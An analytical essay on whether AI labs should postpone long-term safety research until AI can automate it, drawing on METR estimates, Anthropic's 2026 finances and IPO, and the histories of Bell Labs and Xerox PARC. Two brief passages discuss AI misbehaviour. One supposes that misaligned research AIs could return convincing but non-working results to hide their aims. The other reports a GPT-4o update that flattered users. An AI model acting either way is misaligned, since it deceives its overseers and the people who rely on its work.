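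The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent.

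This was more than some well-informed people expected. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

So it is reasonable to ask whether research should wait, but METR's estimate can't be used as D in the formula because it describes one doubling, which may not repeat every year. Some of the change may also come from a single advance in method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

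METR's index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and foundational research rarely consists of such tasks. The estimate also doesn't show whether safety research has sped up. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to look at how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped that check midway.

Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to know by how much.

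Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In July, Kwa (2026) of METR had used a more objective figure, Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

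### What an unfinished agenda is worth

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that early research can guide what later AI systems work on, whereas people who argue for waiting treat it as a small head start on a job that AI will finish. Once AI can do safety research, somebody will have to point it at particular problems, and they can choose only among directions already described well enough to put into a prompt. Without such descriptions, they will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters, while nobody knows how good that judgement is.

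If Nesov is right, a research agenda can be useful even if people would need decades to complete it. His main examples are decision theory and the mathematics of idealised agents, the kind of work that MIRI wound down. The argument matters less for work on interpreting or controlling present-day language models, which may be useful soon anyway. It also holds if transformative AI arrives early, because even a few months spent clarifying an obscure question could improve the instructions given to AI systems that do research.

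The critic Charbel-Raphaël agreed that half a paper on decision theory is better than none, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Deep theory also takes time away from monitoring existing models and from policy work. The theory may be wrong, and handing it to thousands of AI researchers would then entrench the mistake. Theorists who fear that their work is obsolete also have a motive to believe Nesov.

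The size of the discount matters a great deal. The survival calculation counted a late project as worthless. If a project overtaken by AI instead keeps a tenth of its value, then on Kokotajlo's early-2026 dates, a project due in January 2033 must be 2.3 times as good as a quick one, down from 2.7. If it keeps half its value, the multiple falls to 1.5. So with a tenfold discount, Nesov's argument changes the result only slightly and would justify few additional projects. Nobody has measured the discount, and it surely varies between projects. A precise statement of an open problem probably keeps more of its value than half-built software, which an AI could rewrite in an afternoon.

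### Who would run it, and on whose chips

A research agenda can serve as instructions for an AI only if someone gives it to one. Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that the leaders of AI companies will decide what their AI workforce pursues, so a research direction they don't respect will probably not be pursued. He concluded that researchers who make long-term bets should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how the work would help. He also said they should keep good relations with the companies, which may for a time be eager to hire human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents.

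John Wentworth thought this gave the companies too much importance. Several of them have models of similar quality, so if even one sells access, outside researchers can use nearly the best AI on any agenda they like. In his view, these researchers need skill in working with AI more than connections to company management. Lucas Teixeira answered that compute will be the barrier, because once AI can automate research, companies will keep a larger share of their chips for their own projects and outsiders will fall behind. Wentworth doubted that safety research needs much compute.

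Thane Ruthenis raised the possibility that companies will stop selling their best models, for instance because they become too useful for cyberattacks, or will sell them only to vetted customers. Being a little behind would also matter more than it does now. If progress speeds up enough, a 90-day delay could leave someone using a model as far behind the best one as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was behind GPT-4 (2023).

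Events in 2026 partly support Ruthenis, since Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for selected organisations. But any customer can use its Fable models, which are in the same class. The larger gap is between the models Anthropic sells and those it has not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, and its staff were already using unreleased models for research.

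The dispute matters less for a theorist who needs a few copies of a good model than for a team that has to run large experiments on a new training method. Researchers outside a frontier laboratory will therefore find foundational capability research harder to hand over to AI than theoretical work.

### Whether people could trust the results

In another reply to Nesov, a commenter called Haiku said that the AIs doing the research will be misaligned, meaning their aims will differ from what their developers intended. People would then be relying on an untrustworthy assistant to work out how to make AI trustworthy. To keep its aims hidden, a model could return research that looked convincing but didn't work.

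This is a serious problem for Nesov's favourite examples, because people can't test a theory of idealised agents with a short experiment. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that those definitions capture what makes an AI dangerous. Someone has to judge that, and a person who has spent years on the subject is more likely to notice a wrong answer.

The value of human understanding depends on how the work of people and AI combines. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 online essay, compares two possibilities. In the additive model, total progress is the sum of what people and AI do. If people contribute 10 units and AI later contributes 1,000, one more unit of human work raises the total by about 0.1 per cent, so it hardly matters whether anyone does it now. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's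 research, and progress is their understanding multiplied by the AI's effort. Raising human understanding from 10 to 11 then raises the total by 10 per cent, however much the AI does.

METR's findings fit the multiplicative model better for now. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR judged that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role, which would make the additive model more accurate.

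One reader of the essay doubted that human expertise would remain the bottleneck for long. The reader argued that someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem should work on oversight methods, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having two models debate, rather than on the problem itself. Better oversight would let developers use stronger models at the same level of risk, which would benefit everyone's research. The counter-argument was that nobody can measure that level of risk without the fundamental science that oversight was supposed to replace. The reader replied that a safety team can still say whether one plan worries it more than another, which is a modest but workable standard.

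### Forethought's test

In 2026, researchers at Forethought applied the waiting argument to AI strategy, the study of what governments, companies and others should do about advanced AI. They expect AI and growing public interest to increase the world's capacity for this research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.5 to 15. They say people should concentrate for now on questions that bear on decisions that must be made before that increase. They would leave questions about later stages until afterward, unless there is a particular reason to take them up now.

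By this test, people should postpone most work on dividing up distant galaxies, on legal systems for living alongside superintelligence and on much of the problem of aligning it. They should study now whether the AI systems of the next few years might seek power or help someone stage a coup, and which kinds of research to automate first. Forethought's researchers also make an exception for work on basic concepts, because AI may learn to work within a given set of ideas before it can devise better ones, and because some conceptual problems may need so many sequential steps that people have to begin early.

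*Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* argues that it is inefficient to start a project now if people could wait for a forthcoming research tool and still finish before anyone uses the result. Its example is a fictitious five-year study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. Nobody will need the findings until people can get there.

Applying the condition to a tight deadline is risky. Suppose people will need the answer to the ten-year problem in six years. If research speed doubles every year, a team could wait 5.8 years and do all the work in about the last two months. If speed instead doubles only every 18 months, the answer comes half a year late, and if it doubles every two years, more than a year late.

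One critic accepted Forethought's reasoning but objected to using it to rule out topics. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before the answer is needed, human work on it now loses about half its value. Research topics differ so much that the best postponable one may still be more than twice as good as the best urgent one. The value of working now falls by a factor of ten only if the chance is 90 per cent. The critic thought such confidence was rarely justified, because outsiders may not have access to the best AI, decision-makers may need years to absorb an idea, and AI may become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy.

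Forethought's researchers replied that 90 per cent is not so hard to reach, because a very large jump in AI abilities would make many things easy. They suggested that people living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would be much better at thinking about space by the time anyone went to the moon. That may be fair for questions as remote as how to divide galaxies. For anything people might have to decide within ten years, the critic's treatment seems safer, since it lowers a question's priority without removing it from the list.

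Another reader pointed out that strategy consists almost entirely of thinking, which makes it unusually easy to postpone. Preparations such as systems to detect new diseases involve delays that better thinking won't remove. This limits how far a laboratory can apply the test, because foundational research often needs experiments, equipment and people who take years to train.

### What to start now

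The waiting calculation favours starting with the work that AI can't shorten. One of Nesov's readers observed that much of ageing research is following people for years, and that the more data researchers collect now, the more AI will have to work with. The equivalent in AI safety might be a long record of how models' behaviour changes from one generation to the next, since nobody can test a model after its developer has deleted it.

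Engineering is the easiest part of long-term research to put off. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI disagreed widely about how soon automation would come, but all expected engineering to drive it over the following five years. Jurkovic concluded that engineering-heavy projects should wait until engineering is cheap relative to other work. Investors are already backing start-ups built around automated research. Eric Drexler argues in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* that when building becomes easy, the main question is what to build first, so choosing a direction becomes the valuable part of the work.

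Concern about trust is a reason to prioritise oversight research, because without it people can't safely use the AI help they are waiting for. The multiplicative model supports training people who understand a problem deeply, even if AI later replaces their results. Nesov's argument supports stating neglected problems clearly and recording which approaches have failed. A participant in the discussion of additive and multiplicative models also suggested working on problems that are hard to automate now but that a few years of human effort could make easy to automate. Their example was the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit.

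This suggests that in the first year of its three-year programme, the imagined laboratory might use five units of compute a month instead of the 25 its researchers proposed. During that year, a small team would define the problem, run the experiments that need the most calendar time and build ways to check an AI's work. That would leave 35 units a month for updates, enough to keep releasing one every month. The laboratory would run the large experiments in the second year, if AI has by then reduced the compute they need.

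## Do product sales pay for long-term research or crowd it out?

If the imagined laboratory gives its long programme only five units of compute a month in the first year, it can still release a monthly update. Those updates are worth making only if the laboratory gains something from them. Defenders of frequent releases say that sales pay for the chips that research needs, and that researchers learn how to improve a model from how customers use it. The objection is that a company that depends on selling updates will spend the money on more updates.

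### From one release to the next model's chips

A laboratory spends part of what customers pay for a model on inference, the computing needed to answer their queries. It spends the rest on more compute to train a better model, along with money from investors, who pay more for a stake when sales are growing. It then releases the new model and the cycle repeats. The cycle stalls if inference costs nearly as much as customers pay, if the new chips arrive too late, or if customers don't care about the improvement.

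Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion of it on inference. The remaining $1.8 billion would cover about 44 per cent of the $4.1 billion cost of training, before any salaries. Epoch AI based these estimates on press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, based on a draft of the company's prospectus, gives similar figures for revenue (nearly $4.6 billion) and for all compute and infrastructure ($7.33 billion, against the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI's estimates imply). It puts total operating expenses much higher, at $12.65 billion instead of $9.7 billion.

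Sales have since overtaken training costs. The table uses half-year figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which took them from the public version of the filing. The site's figures for research compute are minimum estimates and include the staff's own use of Claude, so they don't match Epoch AI's category exactly.

| Anthropic, $ billion | Revenue | Serving customers | Left over | Training and research compute | Share covered |
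|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 12% |
| All of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 44% |
| First half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | 16.29 | 2.38 | 13.91 | 5.93 | 235% |

Partner fees and marketing reduce the $13.91 billion to about $10.8 billion, which is 1.8 times the spending on research compute. Salaries and other costs slightly exceeded what was left after research compute, so Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year, although it made its first operating profit in the second quarter, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports. The net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge for the rise in the company's value.

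Cheaper inference explains part of the change. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm cited by R&D World, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 per cent to more than 70 per cent by May 2026. Timing explains some of the rest. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand jumped in early 2026, its chip costs stayed roughly at the level set by earlier contracts. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

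The same delay hurt Anthropic in the following quarter, when it needed more compute than it had ordered and rented $5 billion of it at short notice, at much higher prices. Revenue reached $17 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss also included a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations. A successful release therefore pays for cheap research chips about a year later, but it may make chips more expensive in the meantime.

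Investors have mattered less than the size of their investments suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Two of its investors, Amazon and Google, also sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. A few research-first laboratories have raised billions without a product, so sales aren't the only way to pay for research, but none of these laboratories has shown an income that could replace its investors' money.

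### When the loop leaves something for slow work

A growing budget can make it sensible to put products first. Suppose monthly updates let the imagined laboratory's research compute grow by 50 per cent a year from its present 40 units a month, while each update still needs only 30. If the laboratory spends 18 months on updates alone, then gives its long programme all the compute above those 30 units, the programme will have received its full 900 units by month 32. That is four months sooner than if it had started immediately with 25 units a month.

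This result depends on the updates staying the same size. If they keep taking three-quarters of a growing budget, the programme doesn't get its 900 units until month 47. Slower growth also delays the programme. If the budget grows at 20 per cent a year and updates stay fixed at thirty units, it gets the 900 units in month 44. And if the programme consists of six successive six-month experiments, starting in month 18 means finishing in month 54.

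The case for releasing products first is strongest for foundational research that needs a lot of compute but has few steps that must be done in order. It also depends on a manager actually handing over the surplus in month 18. Anthropic's accounts don't show whether this happens, because the research total includes both training for the next release and work with no product attached. The company treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose the split. Its draft prospectus also didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors that such research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that its returns are unclear.

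The loop also creates obligations. By November, Anthropic had signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest contracts alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Many of its biggest customers can leave at short notice, and two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments. This gives Anthropic strong reasons to put its best people on the next release, and it told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive.

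### What a laboratory learns from its customers

People also claim that frequent releases give a laboratory information. A laboratory with a popular product sees what people want from a model and where it fails them, and it can train the next model accordingly.

There is decent evidence that training models on customers' prompts improves products. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI took prompts that customers had submitted through the company's developer interface. Contractors wrote and ranked answers to them, and the researchers trained versions of GPT-3 on the results. Contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers also trained two other versions of GPT-3, each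 on a public collection of language tasks. Contractors preferred the largest customer-prompt model to these versions in 78 and 79 per cent of comparisons, partly because the public collections contained few of the open-ended writing tasks that customers wanted. But the customer-prompt model had also learned from human rankings, which the other two had not, so the prompts explain only some of its advantage.

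That experiment needed tens of thousands of prompts, which a laboratory could gather with one modest product and without frequent updates. Some methods do benefit from frequent releases. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor, described how it trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The method needs data from the latest version of the model, so the company sends new versions to users throughout the day. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

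Training on customer feedback can also make a model behave worse. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train an update of GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the ratings had weakened the effect of another reward that had been limiting the flattery.

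There is little evidence that usage data helps foundational capability research. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had taught a model to reason at length by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model's score on a hard high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and this stage of training used no customer feedback. Reasoning models then drove much of the recent acceleration in capabilities. Safety researchers may gain more from customers, who find failures that no laboratory thought to test for, but a laboratory can get this benefit from a model already in wide use without releasing a new one every month.

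### Why companies underinvest in knowledge

Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, explained in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) why a profitable company might turn down research that is worth doing. Basic research often produces results that are useful to somebody other than the company that paid for them, but the company weighs the full cost against only the part of the benefit it can use or sell. If the imagined laboratory's three-year programme would cost 30 and be worth 100 to the world, but rivals would copy most of it and leave the laboratory with 20, a sensible manager would decline. Most companies also dislike long delays and uncertain results, which makes them even less likely to fund basic research.

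Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), added that it is hard even to sell what one has learned. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. He also argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because some of the new profit only replaces profit the monopolist was already making. So a company that sells large language models would gain less from a radically cheaper way to train AI than a start-up with no existing profits to replace.

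More recent data support the part about rivals. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer matched about 800,000 papers that company researchers published between 1980 and 2015 to the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did.

In AI, for example, Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built the GPT models on it. Frontier laboratories have since become much more secretive about their training methods, roughly as one would expect from this theory. Secrecy lets a company keep more of the value of its capability research, so it should be willing to fund more. But secrecy is imperfect because researchers take what they know to new employers, and laboratories may each pay to discover the same thing.

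Nelson also thought that companies with a broad range of products would do more basic research, because they are more likely to have a use for an unexpected finding. A developer of general-purpose models can probably use almost any advance in training, so frontier laboratories are better placed to fund foundational capability research than most of the companies he had in mind.

Product sales are much less likely to pay for safety research. If a laboratory works out how to detect a model's hidden aims, much of the benefit goes to people who never buy its products, and the laboratory has reason to publish the method so that rivals use it too. Some safety research does lead to products that sell. Training on human preferences, for example, began partly as safety research and became the basis of ChatGPT. But a company that relies on such luck will underfund research that makes a model safer without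 making it more pleasant to use.

### Why organisations drift towards what already works

Nelson and Arrow describe a manager who calculates correctly, but James March, who studied organisations at Stanford, thought a company could neglect long-term research without anyone deciding to. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), he used "exploitation" for refining and using what an organisation already knows, and "exploration" for search, experiment and risk. Exploitation brings fairly reliable returns soon and close to the people who did the work, while the returns from exploration are less certain, take longer and often go to others. An organisation that learns from experience will therefore keep shifting effort towards exploitation, which works well for a while but eventually leaves it stuck with methods it should have abandoned.

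March illustrated this with a simulation of an organisation whose members held beliefs about a reality with many independent features. Members learned from a shared code of accepted practice, and the code was updated towards the beliefs of whichever members were right more often than it was. When members adopted the code quickly, everyone soon agreed, and the organisation ended up knowing less than when they adopted it slowly, because slow learners held on to unusual ideas long enough for those ideas to enter the code. Modest staff turnover also helped, because although newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, what they knew was less likely to be in the code already.

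Under this account, a laboratory's monthly releases give exploitation a great advantage. Within days of an update, the product team has benchmark scores, sales and complaints to learn from. The long-term team may have nothing comparable for two years, and every month somebody will have to justify letting it keep its chips. The programme can shrink from 25 units to 15 and then to five even if no one is hostile to long-term research.

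The less-cited final part of March's paper supports the opposite conclusion. When many rivals compete and only the leader does well, an organisation whose results are average overall but vary widely is more likely to come first than a steady one. If AI companies believe that whoever gets furthest before the transition will take most of the gains, some of them should gamble on unusual capability research. This reasoning applies poorly to safety research, where avoiding the worst result matters more than having a chance at the best.

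### How much pressure investors apply

Publicly traded companies report profits every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts of them. Accounting rules make companies deduct most research spending from profit immediately, even if it pays off ten years later. Cutting research is therefore one of the quickest ways to reach a profit target.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 senior financial executives, mostly at US public companies, and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 80 per cent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance if their company looked likely to miss its earnings target. About 55 per cent would delay a new project in that situation, even if it cost the company a little value. To keep earnings smooth, 78 per cent would give up some value, although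 most of these would accept only a small sacrifice and just 2 per cent of the whole sample would accept a large one.

These answers are to hypothetical questions, but *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), by Stephen Terry, examines what companies actually did. Terry compared US companies whose profits had just met analysts' forecasts with companies that had just missed them. The two groups differ by only a cent or so of profit per share, so they should be much alike unless managers who were about to miss took steps to avoid it. He found that research spending had grown a few percentage points more slowly at the companies that just met forecasts, and that those companies went on to innovate less. Chief executives who just missed were paid less, which gives them a motive to avoid missing.

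He then modelled the whole economy to estimate the overall effect. In the model, pressure to meet targets lowered growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and social welfare by about 1 per cent. The lost growth accumulates, so after 20 years the economy is about 1 per cent smaller than it would have been. Targets also benefit shareholders somewhat in the model by restraining managers who would otherwise spend too much on pet projects.

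For people who expect transformative AI within ten years, a loss that takes decades to build up matters little. They would worry more about a company cancelling a single programme in a bad quarter, and Terry's average doesn't show how often that happens. His companies were also mostly mature businesses that investors judge on profit. Investors in a young AI company pay more attention to sales growth, so their pressure may move researchers from slow work to releases without reducing the research budget, which neither study would detect.

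### Bell Labs

The telephone company AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925. Local telephone companies in the AT&T group paid a small share of their revenue towards research, and Western Electric paid for developing the equipment it made. AT&T had a near-monopoly, and regulators set prices that covered its costs, so in practice telephone subscribers paid for the research in their monthly bills.

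That gave the laboratory a steady income that didn't depend on any single product. Most of its staff still did development work, and the researchers knew what the network needed. In the 1930s Mervin Kelly, the director of research, wanted to replace the mechanical switches in telephone exchanges with electronic ones. The laboratory studied semiconductors to find better components, which led to the transistor in December 1947. AT&T opened its first large exchange with electronic switching in 1965, almost thirty years after Kelly set that goal.

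AT&T used the transistor in its own network, but other companies made most of the money from it. Under the threat of an antitrust suit, AT&T licensed the invention widely from 1952, including to Texas Instruments and the Japanese company that became Sony. A court settlement in 1956 made AT&T license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors out.

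The arrangement ended with AT&T's monopoly in 1984, when a second antitrust case forced it to give up its local telephone companies. AT&T kept Bell Labs but now had to compete for customers, and managers steered research towards work that would help it do so. In 1996 AT&T passed most of the laboratory to a new company, Lucent. Lucent merged with the French firm Alcatel in 2006, and the combined company withdrew from basic research in physics in 2008.

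### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970 and paid for it with profits from its copiers, which patents had protected from competition. Headquarters was on the other side of the country, and that distance did much to insulate the centre from it. Senior research managers defended the centre's budget, and Robert Taylor, who ran much of its computing research, recruited unusually good people and left them to build machines for their own use.

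Xerox's researchers worked quickly. By 1973 they had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could show overlapping windows, and the first version of Ethernet to connect such machines. Xerox was much slower to sell them, and released the Alto's commercial successor, the Star, in 1981 at more than $16,000 a workstation. By then it had let Apple engineers see the work in exchange for the chance to buy $1 million of Apple's shares before Apple went public.

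Xerox earned billions from PARC's laser printer, so the common story that it got nothing from the centre is wrong. Much of PARC's other work went to companies that former employees started or joined, including 3Com, Adobe and Microsoft. The business scholar Henry Chesbrough followed 35 companies that grew out of Xerox's research centres and found that those that went public eventually became worth more, together, than Xerox.

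Xerox had paid for this work with its copier profits, which shrank because of Japanese competition and a 1975 antitrust settlement that made it license its patents. Taylor resigned in 1983 after a quarrel with his managers, and many of his best researchers followed him. Xerox turned PARC into a separate subsidiary in 2002 and gave it to the research institute SRI in 2023.

### How far the two cases carry over

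Both laboratories were funded by profits from a business with little competition, and both declined when competition arrived. Anthropic already faces several rivals with models of similar quality, and customers can switch between them in an afternoon, even though its margin after serving customers, 85 per cent in the first half of 2026, resembles monopoly profit. A bad product cost AT&T very little in the 1950s, but a few months of weaker models may have slowed Anthropic's growth. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' dislike of three successive versions of Opus and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

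A programme on the scale of Bell Labs' electronic exchange, with a clear aim in 2026, would finish in the 2050s, too late for anyone who expects transformative AI by 2035. PARC is a more encouraging example, because a well-funded team that was free to choose its own research produced several foundational advances in about three years. Xerox then lost time turning a prototype into a product that its sales force understood. Frontier laboratories have mostly solved that problem, since a new training method can reach customers in the next model. Having products may therefore help laboratories put foundational capability research to use before a deadline, provided the research gets done.

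Whether the company that pays for research captures its value also matters less to society than to the company. The world benefited greatly from the transistor and the windowed screen, largely because the firms that paid for them failed to keep them to themselves. The same outcome would be welcome for safety research, but it may not be for a capability advance that brings several companies closer to dangerous systems at once.

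People tend to remember these two laboratories because they were exceptional. Many other comfortably profitable companies funded central research laboratories in the same decades, and most of them invented nothing as important as the transistor. Insulation from commercial pressure seems to have given researchers time whether or not they were talented.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in one of the largest offerings on record. The Associated Press reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the sale, listed the company as the seller of 97 per cent of the shares, so nearly all of the money was for Anthropic's own use.

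The $81 billion is a great deal of research money by any earlier standard, enough to pay for nine times the compute Anthropic used in the first half of 2026. But it would cover less than ten months of the company's five largest contracts, which Tom's Hardware expects to cost $103 billion a year. A listing makes it easier to raise more by selling further shares, or to use shares to pay for acquisitions and staff, but only while investors view the company favorably.

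Anthropic's founders have tried to make sure that investors can't give them orders. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. As a further defence, only about a third of the directors will come up for election each year once most founders have left, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Hiltzik's column in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), is more critical, saying that ordinary shareholders will have no say in how the company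 is run.

According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Anthropic also tells investors that it wants to help bring humanity safely into an era of transformative AI, and warns them that its founders' decisions may reduce the value of the shares. But its legal duty to pursue the public benefit is loose, because the directors largely decide for themselves how to measure that benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the station that the real test will come when the benefit becomes costly. The plan the company describes is also impatient. In Mowshowitz's reading, it centres on "closing the loop", meaning AI that does the work of improving AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

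The founders' 50.1 per cent stops other shareholders from outvoting them, but it doesn't protect the company from a fall in its share price, which would make new capital more expensive just when the company has to pay for compute. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value the shares lower because of the public benefit duty alone.

Before Anthropic listed, investors had already begun to judge it on its quarterly results. Its third-quarter revenue was 47 per cent higher than the previous quarter's and about 12 times higher than a year earlier. But revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, so *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) led with the slowdown. Mowshowitz noted that prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4 per cent on the news. Fortune reported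 that the shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing but were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December.

Losing staff may be the biggest risk to long-term research after a company goes public. Shai Bernstein, in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), compared US companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the market falls after they file, so he used those market swings to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. The patents of the newly listed companies became less influential. Many of their best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less valuable work, although the companies also hired new people and bought inventions from outside. The founders' special share does not prevent these departures. Researchers who can easily sell their stock can afford to leave,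 and their leaving harms a five-year programme more than it harms a monthly update.

Anthropic will now have to publish its research spending every quarter. A cut after a weak quarter would fit the pattern Terry found. If the company instead moves people and chips from foundational research to the next Claude model, the total will stay the same and shareholders will have no way to detect the shift.

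## Can one organisation hold back while its rivals release?

Competitors can push a laboratory away from slow work as strongly as shareholders can. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wanted AI to develop more slowly and says competition made that impossible. In August 2025 he told Steve Rose of the Guardian that, given the choice, he would have "left it in the lab for longer" (reprinted in Fanatical Futurist, *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster*, 2025).

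Hassabis described the alternative at Stanford's business school, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June. He would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where leading scientists could criticise one another's ideas and understand each step before taking the next. AGI would then have come "maybe 10 years later". Meanwhile, researchers would have turned parts of the work into specialised tools that brought the public some of the benefits. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Decades of laboratory work had established about 150,000 structures. DeepMind predicted 200 million and released them for free, and Hassabis says three million researchers now use AlphaFold.

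Chatbots ended that plan. Hassabis had not expected models to learn so much from internet text without acting in the world. Once models could learn this way, companies could improve them with engineering and money, and they raced to do so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He concedes that the public has gained something, since anyone can now use nearly the best AI within a few months of when the laboratories that build it can.

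Hassabis was already urging caution a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, when he told a reporter that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). But his plan needed everyone who could build such systems to join the collaboration or stay out of the field. Google's researchers had published the transformer in 2017, so many people could build them.

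### How quickly a lead disappears

A laboratory with the best model can charge more for it and recruit people who want to work on it. If it stops releasing, its rivals keep improving, and after some months its customers can get something better elsewhere. It then has less revenue to spend on compute and may lose researchers who want people to use their work, and these losses can hold it back even after it resumes releasing.

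An organisation that holds back may also lose influence over other companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A laboratory can do this only if people want to join it. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set such an example while in second place.

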